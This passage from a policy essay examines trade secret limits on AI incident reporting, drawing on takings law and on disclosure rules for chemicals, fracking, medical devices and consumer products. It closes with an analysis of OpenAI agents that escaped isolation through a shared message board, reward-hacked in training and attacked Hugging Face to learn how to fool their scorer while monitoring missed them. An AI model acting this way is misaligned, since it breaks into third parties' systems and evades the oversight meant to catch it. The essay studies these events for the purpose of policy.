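In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms was automatically a taking because it appropriated the farmers' right to exclude people from their land. Companies argue that publishing a trade secret must also be an automatic taking, since a trade secret is little more than a right to exclude others. If courts accepted this, the government would have to pay even if publication served an important purpose. However, the Court also said in *Cedar Point*, citing *Monsanto*, that health and safety inspections are generally not takings when they are a condition of a license.

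The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals considered all of these precedents in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain large price increases and report their costs and profits. The state posts this information online, but it can post a trade secret only if the public interest requires it. By the end of 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had not published any of them. PhRMA, the manufacturers' trade association, sued, arguing that publishing a trade secret under this law would always be a taking.

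The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument. Judge Koh wrote that *Monsanto* required the flexible three-factor test, and that it was far from clear whether the rule for a total loss of value applied to anything except land. Oregon's law resembled the pesticide law after 1978, because it gave manufacturers notice that the state might publish their secrets. She also found that access to the heavily regulated market for medicines was a benefit, much like access to the pesticide market, and that the case was closer to *Monsanto* than to *Horne*.

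The Ninth Circuit held only that some publications under Oregon's law would not be takings, and it said that a company's expectations could vary with the secret and the public interest involved. PhRMA's petition for Supreme Court review (2026) exaggerated the ruling by saying that drug manufacturers could now "never assert takings claims" over their trade secrets.

The First and Ninth Circuits therefore disagree about whether the right to sell a product can justify making a company give up a secret. The Ninth Circuit's view matters more for now because it covers California, where many of the largest AI developers are based. But Koh relied on more than a century of drug regulation. An AI developer could argue that its industry has no such history, though that will become less true as more AI laws take effect.

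### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The first major test of these arguments in AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used to train each system. The law covers systems that Californians have been able to use since January 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including:

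- where the data came from or who owns it
- how much data there is, and of what kind
- whether it includes personal information or intellectual property
- how the developer cleaned or modified it

The law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and those developed for national security. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. Developers post the summaries themselves, so no agency has to decide what to release.

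Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in December 2025 and set out its takings claim the following month in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The company argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them were trade secrets, and said it strictly limited which employees could see this information. Citing *Cedar Point*, it claimed that the law was automatically a taking because it appropriated xAI's right to keep the information from others.

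xAI also argued that it would win under the three *Penn Central* factors. It had started developing its trade secrets in early 2023, a year before a legislator introduced the bill, so it could not have expected to lose them. Competitors would use the summaries to copy its models, while consumers cared about how well a model worked and not about what was in its datasets. It concluded that the law had no valid public purpose. That goes too far, because *Monsanto* upheld the provision letting the EPA use one company's data for a rival's application, even though the rivals were the most direct beneficiaries.

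On March 4, 2026, the federal trial court refused to block the California law because xAI had described its trade secrets too abstractly. As Musser explains, the company had not shown that the high-level disclosures the law required threatened any of them. xAI had also posted a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. The company feared that California would demand more, but the state had not yet done so.

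A company that argues a law would reveal its trade secret has to tell the court enough about the secret to show that it would. Doing so in a public filing could expose the secret, but courts can seal such filings, so the need for secrecy does not excuse a vague claim.

The ruling is not a final judgment, and it does not decide whether a law that did reveal a valuable dataset would be a taking. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending in June 2026, according to Musser. The Ninth Circuit judges would normally have to follow their court's own earlier decision on Oregon's drug law, which makes the claim of an automatic taking especially difficult. xAI has a better argument about systems it released before the law existed. Hattingh notes that California cannot easily describe disclosure as a condition of entering its market when the developer has already entered and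 can no longer opt out.

### How much should lawmakers worry?

Hattingh, writing for the think tank LawAI before the ruling, predicted that xAI would struggle to find a trade secret in such a general summary. Musser, writing in *Lawfare* three months after the ruling, agrees that high-level disclosures are mostly safe but expects more conflict as laws demand more detail. AI developers depend heavily on trade secrets because copyright and patents protect little of what makes a model valuable. Model weights, for example, are produced by a mathematical process and lack the human author that copyright requires. Competitors and attackers can exploit even fairly small disclosures about how a developer trains its models.

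The ruling supports Hattingh's reading of AB 2013, but it does not refute Musser's warning, which is about more demanding laws. For incident reports, Hattingh's view applies to a short public notice, while Musser's applies to a root cause analysis that quotes the developer's instructions and detection rules. Musser probably somewhat overstates the danger in California, because the article barely discusses the Oregon decision. Elsewhere in the country, Musser is right that courts have given little guidance.

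Musser also recommends that lawmakers give companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, so that courts have less reason to strike down a whole law. The recommendation is sensible, but *Monsanto* supports it less than Musser suggests. The arbitration in that case determined what a company owed a rival when the EPA relied on the rival's data. The pesticide law offered no payment for disclosure to the public. The Court also did not decide whether the arbitration system was constitutional.

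Musser's point about emergencies may be more useful for incident reports. The government does not always have to pay for property it takes in an emergency, and states have traditionally had more freedom when they protect public health. If agents are exploiting a flaw in widely used software, a government could rely on this principle to publish a developer's description of the flaw. The principle would be much harder to invoke for a report about a problem that everyone fixed a year ago.

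Hattingh observes that early rules shape what companies can later claim to have expected. If states keep every incident report secret for ten years, developers will build their businesses around that secrecy, and a legislature that later ends it may face stronger claims. Lawmakers can still change the rules for future reports, but doing so would be easier now.

### Are the facts of an accident property?

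A company has a much weaker property claim to most facts about an accident than to a cigarette recipe or a training dataset. Companies spend money on recipes and datasets because they expect to profit from having something their competitors lack. An accident isn't the result of such an investment, and the facts about it are often neither secret nor useful to a competitor.

The results of an investigation are closer to Monsanto's data, which also concerned safety and was expensive to produce. But pesticide data was also valuable because a rival could use it to get its own product registered. In the United States, a developer does not need another company's incident analysis to get permission to sell a model, so incident reports lack that value.

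A trade secret that counts as property may still survive partial disclosure. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that when a trade secret is a collection of information, publishing some of it may leave most of the value intact. In the earlier example, the government could publish that the monitoring software looked for known hacking tools and missed an agent that wrote its own. Other developers would learn what to check in their own systems, while the detection rules would stay secret.

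## How do other safety laws limit trade secret claims?

Makers of chemicals, medical devices and consumer products also have to tell the US government about harm their products may have caused, and Congress has limited their secrecy claims. Some laws list safety facts that a company cannot keep secret. Others require the company to justify a claim when filing it, end the claim after some years, or allow disclosure only to people who need the information. Most of these rules could work for AI incident reports, but the record in chemicals and fracking suggests that companies claim too much information as secret when nobody checks their claims.

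### Safety facts that companies cannot keep secret

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, lets companies claim confidentiality for much of what they send EPA, but it denies protection to most health and safety studies. It defines these as "any study of any effect" of a chemical on health or the environment, including the underlying information. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, this exception covers chemicals already on sale and those that companies must test or notify EPA about. The exception does not let EPA reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture.

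EPA may not use Exemption 4 to refuse a FOIA request for an unprotected study, so the requester doesn't have to argue about whether the study is commercial or whether its release would harm the company.

In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit decided how much of a document counts as a study. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argued that the entire report did. EPA's rule excluded details such as the submitting company's name, marketing plans and costs. The court sided with EPA because these details do not concern the chemical's effects on people or the environment. It also held that TSCA generally permits EPA to publish non-confidential information on its own initiative but does not always require it to.

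EPA has not always followed the law. After Congress strengthened TSCA in 2016, the Environmental Defense Fund and the legal group Earthjustice reviewed applications for hundreds of new chemicals and found that EPA routinely concealed documents, including safety studies, that companies had wrongly claimed as confidential (Earthjustice's *EPA's Secret Chemical Problem, Unveiled*). Five environmental organizations sued, and in August 2024 a federal court in Washington, D.C., found that TSCA's requirement to publish safety data on new chemicals gives the public a "freestanding right to information" (*US District Court in DC Breaks New Ground for TSCA Transparency*, 2024).

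Section 10 of the federal pesticide law, which was at issue in *Monsanto*, similarly distinguishes safety data from manufacturing processes. *Data Disclosure for Chemical Evaluations* explains that people who want the safety data must first affirm that they will not pass it to multinational competitors.

A law on AI incidents could likewise list the basic facts that developers may not keep secret, while still protecting source code and detection rules. Lawmakers should not copy EPA's definition exactly, because it lets a company claim that its own name is confidential, and an incident report is much less useful if nobody knows whose model was involved.

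California, New York and Illinois would first have to narrow their blanket exemptions for incident reports. Congress could instead write the list into a federal reporting law. Agency lawyers, probably with advice from engineers, would then decide whether a passage was on the list, which is easier than deciding whether releasing the passage would hurt the developer's business.

### Justifying a claim when filing it

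Before 2016, companies rarely had to explain their confidentiality claims under TSCA unless EPA challenged them. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained information they claimed was confidential. EPA did not have the staff to investigate many claims. It challenged about 14 a year, mostly over safety studies of chemicals already in use, and companies withdrew nearly all of the challenged claims.

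That record suggests that many other claims would also have failed if EPA had challenged them. It does not show how many, because EPA had picked those 14 for looking both inappropriate and important. GAO noted that a 1992 EPA study had found extensive problems with inappropriate claims, and that EPA had no newer data.

TSCA also requires companies to report information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. These reports are the closest chemical equivalent of AI incident reports. Companies claimed that the identities of more than 40% of the chemicals in reports filed in fiscal years 2006 through 2009 were secret, according to EPA figures cited in Common Dreams (2010), so the public could learn that a chemical was dangerous without learning which one it was. In 2010 EPA began reviewing such claims more systematically, and it later set a goal of examining more than 22,000 old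 cases that might contain safety studies (EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA*).

Since 2016, a company has had to make its claim when it submits the information. It must state that:

- it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential
- no other federal law requires disclosure
- it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm
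- it has a reasonable basis to believe that others could not readily discover the information through reverse engineering

An authorized official must certify that the statement is true. The company must usually substantiate the claim, though the law exempts some categories of information, such as manufacturing processes, customer names and production volumes. To keep a chemical's identity secret, the company must supply a generic name that describes the chemical's structure as specifically as possible without revealing the secret.

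EPA must review every claim over the identity of a chemical already on sale and at least a quarter of other non-exempt claims, and it has 90 days to decide each one. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives counts of the results. National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* and an archived EPA page give two earlier counts.

| Cases decided since June 2016 | All reviewed claims approved | All reviewed claims denied |
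|---|---|---|
| Received by June 2019 | 523 | 5 |
| As published by January 2021 | 882 | 602 |
| Received by April 2025 | 6,483 | 3,042 |

By April 2025, EPA had decided 10,693 cases and rejected at least some of a company's claims in 39% of them. That share includes 1,168 cases in which it approved some claims and denied others. Companies had withdrawn all their claims in another 573 cases, which are not counted in the total.

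These figures are better evidence of excessive claims than the 14 challenges a year, because EPA did not choose most of the cases for looking suspicious. But a denial can mean that a company failed to explain its claim properly, not that the information was worthless to competitors. In 2021, EPA also began counting most submissions about several chemicals as several cases, so the totals in the last row are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. The figures also don't show whether companies now make fewer claims than they did before 2016.

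The sharp change after 2019 suggests that the outcome also depends on how strictly officials review claims. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that EPA had approved 97.8% of early claims in whole or in part, and had given the same one-sentence reason 608 times. The reason was only that the submission met the law's requirements and the substantiation was adequate.

EPA's reviews have also made hidden information public. The agency released the identities of 377 formerly confidential chemicals in October 2021 and 579 more in August 2023, some of them because of its reviews.

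Upfront substantiation would suit AI incident reports if developers had more time to provide it. A developer that has to report within 72 hours should spend that time fixing the problem rather than explaining competitive harm. It could mark sensitive passages in the first report and justify withholding them a month later, or when it files the root cause analysis. A plain description of whatever it removed, such as "rules for recognizing known hacking tools", would serve the same purpose as a generic name.

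The agency that receives the report would have to review the claims and would need staff who understand how developers build and monitor AI agents. A federal agency could borrow them from NIST, while California's Office of Emergency Services would probably have to hire them. The workload should be manageable at first, since NHTSA has tried to answer hundreds of confidentiality requests a year. It could grow quickly if near misses became reportable, so the agency might review every claim about a serious incident and only a sample of the rest.

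The D.C. Circuit's 2024 decision also struck down a part of EPA's rule under which a manufacturer could lose its protection if a company that bought its chemical did not claim confidentiality. That part covered buyers that did not know the chemical's exact identity and reported on it using a public reference number. A bank that reports an incident with an AI agent may likewise know little about the developer's secrets, so its failure to claim them should not count against the developer.

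### Fracking and the cost of unchecked claims

Oil and gas companies fracture underground rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals under high pressure. They list the ingredients on FracFocus, an industry-supported website that 23 states require them to use. In most states they can write "trade secret" instead of naming a chemical, and state officials do little or nothing to check these claims.

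Companies have used this option more and more. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found that 83% of filings from 2014 through 2022 withheld at least one ingredient. The share rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. An earlier EPA analysis of more than 39,000 filings had found a share of 70%, according to Inside Climate News' *Fracking Companies Keep 10% of Chemicals Secret, EPA Says*. Underhill and colleagues found that companies most commonly withheld 10% to 25% of the entries in a filing. But even one withheld chemical may matter, because researchers cannot study the health effects of a chemical they cannot identify.

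FracFocus tried to reduce trade secret claims by changing its form. The traditional form lists the ingredients under each commercial product, so a competitor could use it to copy the product. The new form has one list of products and another of chemicals, without showing which chemical belongs to which product. Companies that used it would have less reason to keep the chemicals secret.

Companies withheld information in only 56% of the first 1,036 filings in the new format, compared with 91% of traditional ones. FracFocus made the new format the default in 2016, but its advantage had disappeared by the end of 2018. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) reports that companies withheld an ingredient in 76% of new-format filings and 93% of traditional ones in the third quarter of 2016. In the last quarter of 2018,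 the figures were 88% and 85%.

The early users may have been more willing to disclose. The later results also show that companies can keep claiming secrecy after they have lost much of their competitive reason for it. A well-designed AI incident form would help separate harmless facts from sensitive ones, but developers might still mark both as secret if nothing discouraged it.

Wyoming required companies to justify their trade secret claims to a state commission. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the commission had approved claims without enough support. In 2014 the Wyoming Supreme Court told the lower court to apply the narrow definition of a trade secret from federal FOIA cases. In a settlement the following year, the commission agreed to demand more detailed justifications. For the requirement to work, the commission also needed a clear standard and someone outside the industry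 to challenge its decisions.

### Claims that expire

Most confidentiality claims under TSCA now last ten years. EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires. To extend the claim, the company must apply at least 30 days before it expires and explain why it still needs secrecy. EPA can grant any number of ten-year extensions if the company justifies each one. Claims that companies do not have to substantiate, such as those covering manufacturing processes, do not expire on this schedule.

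Before Congress adopted the rule, chemical industry representatives told GAO that having to renew claims would not be disruptive if the deadline came at least five years after filing. They accepted that the information may not need the permanent protection Tesla requests from NHTSA.

The first claims began to expire on June 22, 2026. EPA (2026) had published a list of the earliest ones in April and planned to update it monthly. The process will affect several thousand submissions through the end of 2027, according to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*. It is too early to tell how many claims companies will abandon.

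Information can stay secret longer than the rule suggests for two reasons. First, under EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), companies can ask the agency to consider the explanation they gave with the original filing, except for chemical identities. An explanation from 2016 may have little bearing on competition in 2026. Second, if EPA fails to send a warning on time or to finish its review, it keeps the information secret until it has done both.

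Ten years of trade secret protection would be far too long for most AI incident reports. A developer may replace a model within months, and an account of how one of its 2026 models evaded monitoring will probably be of only historical interest by 2036. Two years would be a more reasonable starting point, with extensions for methods the developer still uses. The agency holding the report should require new evidence for each extension and publish passages when their protection expires, so that nobody has to file a FOIA request to learn they are available.

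The agency should check separately for security risks before it releases an expired passage, because a weakness in an old safeguard may survive in newer models or in copies that customers still run. It could ask CISA whether attackers could still exploit the weakness. Because of *Monsanto*, the law should also state the expiry date before developers file their reports.

### Access for doctors and emergency workers

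The Toxic Substances Control Act gives some people access to a chemical's confidential identity without making it public. A doctor or nurse treating someone exposed to the chemical can obtain its identity from EPA, but must explain the need in writing, sign a confidentiality agreement and use the information only for that purpose. Health and environmental professionals who work for government agencies have the same right.

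In an emergency, EPA must give the information to responding doctors, poison control staff, police officers or firefighters who ask for it and have a reasonable basis for thinking they need it. If the company wants a written statement and a confidentiality agreement, the responder can supply them after receiving the information. The law also requires EPA to disclose confidential information more widely if it determines this is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment, however much disclosure would harm the company.

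Limited sharing can be useful even when there is no emergency. Before the 2016 reform, TSCA generally kept EPA from sharing confidential data with state officials, but EPA and chemical companies cooperated to give Illinois access for a study. GAO reports that Illinois regulators used the toxicity data to identify chemicals that emergency planners should know about. They also found possible violations of state law, including by companies that had reported a chemical to EPA but not to the state.

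This approach fits AI incidents well when an agent is still inside someone's network. Suppose an agent has entered a hospital's computers, and the developer's confidential report lists the hidden files it tends to leave behind. The hospital's security staff need that list immediately, but they can use it without being free to publish it.

FOIA generally does not let an agency release a record to one requester and refuse it to everyone else, so Congress would have to create a separate right to this kind of access. CISA could review the requests, since it already works with organizations that hackers have attacked, though it would need someone on duty at all hours. The agreement would have to forbid commercial use, which would be hard to enforce if the victim were a rival AI developer. In that case CISA could give the information to an outside security firm working for the victim.

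### Medical devices: publish the report and remove the secrets

Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report. The FDA puts most of the reports in MAUDE, a public database searchable by manufacturer or device.

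Before disclosing a medical device report, the FDA removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and details that would identify patients. It also withholds the names of people who reported voluntarily. The manufacturer's name and a description of what happened normally stay in the report. A report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

The database makes public only the reports that go into it. From 1999, the FDA let some manufacturers report familiar problems in summaries that did not appear in MAUDE. Kaiser Health News reported in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this separate system since 2016. The FDA then ended the program and published the old data. A reporting shortcut, rather than an excessive trade secret claim, had kept these common failures from the public.

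Of these systems, this is probably the closest to what a public database of AI incidents would look like. The agency would publish every report by default, and its own staff would remove passages that met the legal test, instead of withholding the whole narrative as NHTSA does with Tesla's. To adapt this system to AI, reviewers would have to look for security weaknesses as well as business secrets, and might have to delay a report until the developer had fixed the flaw. They would also need to keep routine incidents in the database, because a failure that looks trivial once may matter if it happens 500 times.

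### Injury records that employers had to share

Employers in many industries must complete Form 300A, an annual summary of workplace injuries and illnesses. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had released these forms for years, but after *Argus Leader* it argued that they were confidential commercial information.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the policy. In its *Reply Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020), it pointed out that employers must post the form in a conspicuous place at work for three months. They must also give a free copy within one business day to any current or former employee who asks, and the employee can pass it on to anyone. OSHA had also announced that it would publish the data, so employers had no assurance of privacy.

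OSHA replied that sharing information with employees does not make it public. It cited an earlier case in which a company had shown information to employees and others, but only under a confidentiality agreement or a court order. Public Citizen answered that the rules for Form 300A contained no such limits. OSHA also cited employers who had said that the data was confidential, but Public Citizen argued that these statements showed only that the employers wanted it to be confidential.

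Federal courts rejected OSHA's position in 2020. One of the cases, which Varadarajan also cites, concerned injury records from Amazon warehouses. Employers could not customarily keep the information private when the law required them to share it without restrictions. OSHA later began publishing the summaries online.

Lawmakers could apply the same reasoning to AI incidents by requiring a developer to send every affected organization a short account of what happened, and prohibiting the developer from demanding secrecy. It would then be very hard for the developer to claim that the same account was confidential in a government file. Officials would have to review the claim only if someone disputed whether the two accounts matched.

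The notice would need to include the important facts. The workplace cases were easier than the *Washington Post*'s case against NHTSA because employees could obtain the form that OSHA was withholding, while Tesla's drivers could see only their own cars' data.

A developer may have an even weaker trade secret claim over what its users report. Varadarajan cites a 2021 ruling that consumer complaints about Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial information. By the same reasoning, a customer's complaint that an AI agent deleted the customer's files would belong in the public record, even if the developer's explanation of the bug did not.

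### Consumer products: let the company object first

The Consumer Product Safety Act, by contrast, gives companies a chance to contest disclosure. Under section 6(b), the Consumer Product Safety Commission generally has to notify a manufacturer at least 15 days before publishing information from which the public could identify it. The manufacturer can comment, and the Commission must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. If the manufacturer objects that the information is inaccurate and the Commission decides to publish it anyway, the Commission must notify the manufacturer again, and the manufacturer can sue. The Commission can shorten the notice periods if public health and safety require it.

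These rules protect a company's reputation, while another part of section 6 covers trade secrets. The rules also apply to FOIA requests. In 1974 two consumer groups asked the Commission for accident reports about televisions. The Commission agreed to release them, and the manufacturers sued. In 1980 the Supreme Court held in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* that the Commission had to follow section 6(b) before releasing the reports.

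The law gives even more protection to reports that companies must file about dangerous defects in their own products. The Commission usually cannot disclose these reports unless the company agrees or the Commission has started a case against the company, accepted a plan to fix the problem, or found that public safety requires disclosure.

Delays in disclosure can be dangerous. In April 2019 *Consumer Reports* linked the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, a sloping infant sleeper, to at least 32 deaths, using data that the Commission had released by mistake without removing the manufacturer's name. Until then, Fisher-Price had been able to keep the pattern from parents without a trade secret claim. It recalled the sleeper four days after the article appeared.

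Section 6(b) would work badly for AI incidents because other organizations may be running the same agent during the 15-day notice period, and a well-funded developer could dispute the accuracy of almost any early account. But giving developers a short chance to object does prevent mistakes, because an official may not realize that a harmless-looking phrase reveals how a safeguard works.

In 2008 Congress struck a better compromise for complaints from the public by ordering the Consumer Product Safety Commission to create a database, now at SaferProducts.gov, where consumers and others can report harm. The Commission sends each eligible report to the manufacturer and normally publishes it ten business days later, along with the manufacturer's comments if it requests that. The manufacturer can ask the Commission to remove confidential information or correct a serious error, but it cannot stop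 publication merely by objecting.

An AI agency could use a similar procedure with a shorter deadline, such as five business days. The developer could object that a passage reveals a trade secret or an unfixed security flaw, but not that it makes the company look bad. If the agency's reviewers had not accepted the objection by the deadline, they would publish the report without the disputed words. This would give the developer a reason to object quickly and narrowly, and the agency could not keep the whole report secret by failing to decide.

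## Which details are both commercially secret and needed for safety?

OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published long accounts of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so outsiders can check which details a developer might fairly call secret. Most of what other developers need to prevent a similar break-in would be of little commercial use to a competitor. The main exceptions are how OpenAI trained the model that did most of the hacking, how much work OpenAI allowed each agent to do, and the agents' written reasoning about their tasks.

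OpenAI could hardly claim secrecy for anything in its report to the EU's AI Office that it has already made public. A dispute over that report would therefore be about whatever OpenAI left out of its public account.

### What OpenAI and the investigators published

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they shared an internal service for downloading software and worked out how to leave messages on it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw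 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After an alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21. When Hugging Face published a detailed technical account on July 29, OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in late August.

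The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a 91-page investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three investigators had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could tell readers whether the company had removed something important that the text did not describe. METR reported no such omission. It marked several redactions OpenAI made for "IP", or intellectual property, and these are the best available guide to what the company considers commercially secret about the incident.

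### Eight kinds of detail

No court or agency has ruled on any of these details, so the entries on commercial value and danger are judgments.

| Detail | What OpenAI has kept secret | Would a rival profit from it? | Who could use it to prevent a repeat? | Would it help attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Very little | No | Victims checking their own records, and regulators | No |
| Model identity | Most details of the internal model | Not from a name or version | Customers using the same model | Hardly |
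| Task given | The exact instructions | Probably not | Developers running similar tests | Hardly |
| Number of agents | Some exact figures on how much each agent did | Possibly, from the amount of work per agent | Developers deciding which tasks to watch most closely | Hardly |
| Training method | Most of it | Yes | Other developers | Only those able to train a model |
| Monitoring failure | The rules its monitors use | Somewhat | Other developers, and regulators | Yes, if they learned the rules |
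| Root cause | Most of the agents' reasoning, and details of training | Somewhat | Other developers, and people who design tests | Yes, until someone fixes the software flaws |
| Fixes | Exact settings | Somewhat | Other developers | Yes, if they learned the settings |

The first row is easy to settle because OpenAI published a timeline with many events timed to the minute. The timeline would help anyone whose systems the agents touched. Shared details had proved useful earlier, on July 20, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in to its own systems, which helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same incident.

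Model identity is nearly as easy. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so customers have an obvious interest in knowing about it. OpenAI said the internal model was similar in scale and that it had trained the model to persist and to work with other agents, but it redacted some context about the model's training and use from METR's report.

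OpenAI never meant to release the internal model, so a US requester could question whether details about it are commercial information. The answer may depend on whether the model would have contributed to OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data. METR did not investigate whether it would have.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

Some of the most useful details in OpenAI's report are embarrassing. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software service as a message board, and they advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the service had failed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7, one day before the events that led to the break-in began.

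OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Another developer can use this information to check who in its own company would receive such an alert, whether that person would recognize what it meant, and whether they could stop a test.

A rival could not use these facts to build a better model, though OpenAI might lose customers over them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them voluntarily. In a confidential report to a government, a more defensive company might have labeled the same passage "internal incident response procedures" and claimed that competitors could copy them.

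### The agents' instructions and the effort allowed

OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that ExploitGym comes with standard templates that developers can use unchanged or customize. According to METR's general description of the instructions, OpenAI told each agent to attack its target through one particular flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach.

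Rivals can get the templates themselves, so this wording is worth little to them, but it may matter for safety. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI changed both at once, so the experiment does not show how much the wording alone contributed. Other developers would need to see the original instructions to find out. OpenAI would have little commercial reason to withhold them unless it had customized the templates in a valuable way.

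The amount of work each agent could do is a harder case. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the more they reasoned. It said it had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. METR wrote that transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), but OpenAI redacted some of the exact quantities.

METR also redacted part of the name of an agent that took over much of the planning from the one that had started the message board. The two agents had the same task, but the one that took over had a larger budget, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR replaced the end of its name with "[big]", so the missing part was probably a number that a rival could have used to estimate the budget.

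This seemingly trivial redaction addresses a reasonable concern. A competitor that knew the budgets would learn how much computing OpenAI thinks is worth spending on a hard problem. But a developer trying to prevent a similar incident would like to know at what point agents tend to start misbehaving. OpenAI could meet most of that need with relative figures, such as how much the risk rose each time it doubled the budget.

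### How OpenAI trained the model

Secrecy and safety conflict most over the details of training. OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally rewarded the internal model for cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment they had no permission to use.

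Other developers can act on this by looking for exercises that agents cannot complete honestly and checking whether they are rewarding agents that get around the rules. But they cannot tell how common such exercises were in OpenAI's training, which other rewards the company used, or whether training the model to be persistent made the cheating worse. The answers would help safety researchers, but could also help a rival build a more persistent agent. OpenAI calls persistence "crucial for solving complex tasks", so it could easily show that the method has commercial value.

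The independent investigation did not fill this gap, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out how the behavior arose during training and how developers could correct it. METR considers these questions central. Shortly after the break-in, METR urged companies to record such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Investigators, ideally independent researchers, would examine what drove an agent's misbehavior and how training and deployment produced it.

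OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for a narrow scope, since the investigators had little time and its own inquiry was still going on. But the narrow scope leaves outsiders with only the company's account on the question where they most need help.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI wrote that the agents wanted to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions to their tasks. METR found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They had read the public paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would examine how they had obtained each answer, though OpenAI had not switched on that check. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

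The two explanations suggest different precautions. A developer that accepts OpenAI's explanation might concentrate on hiding the answers. After reading METR's, it would also consider how agents think it grades them, and might tell them plainly that they can report a task as impossible. That could make a real difference, because OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

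METR reached its conclusion by studying the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The investigators included more than 100 verbatim extracts in their private report to OpenAI, but the company limited the public version to 30. Rivals can train their own models on another model's reasoning, but they would need far more than a hundred short extracts. OpenAI may instead have feared that the wording would reveal something about its training methods.

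Paraphrasing some of the extracts probably did little harm, because readers can still follow METR's argument. But they cannot check it against the full transcripts, and METR itself had doubts about parts of its analysis. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and sometimes described malicious behavior too charitably. A second team could look for mistakes if it had access to the same transcripts, which would not have to be published.

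### Details that could help an attacker

Some details are dangerous to publish whether or not they are trade secrets. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software, and OpenAI reported them to JFrog and helped it check the repairs. Publishing the flaws before JFrog had fixed them would have endangered every other organization running the software. This reason for secrecy mostly disappears once users have installed the repairs, whereas a training method may stay valuable for much longer.

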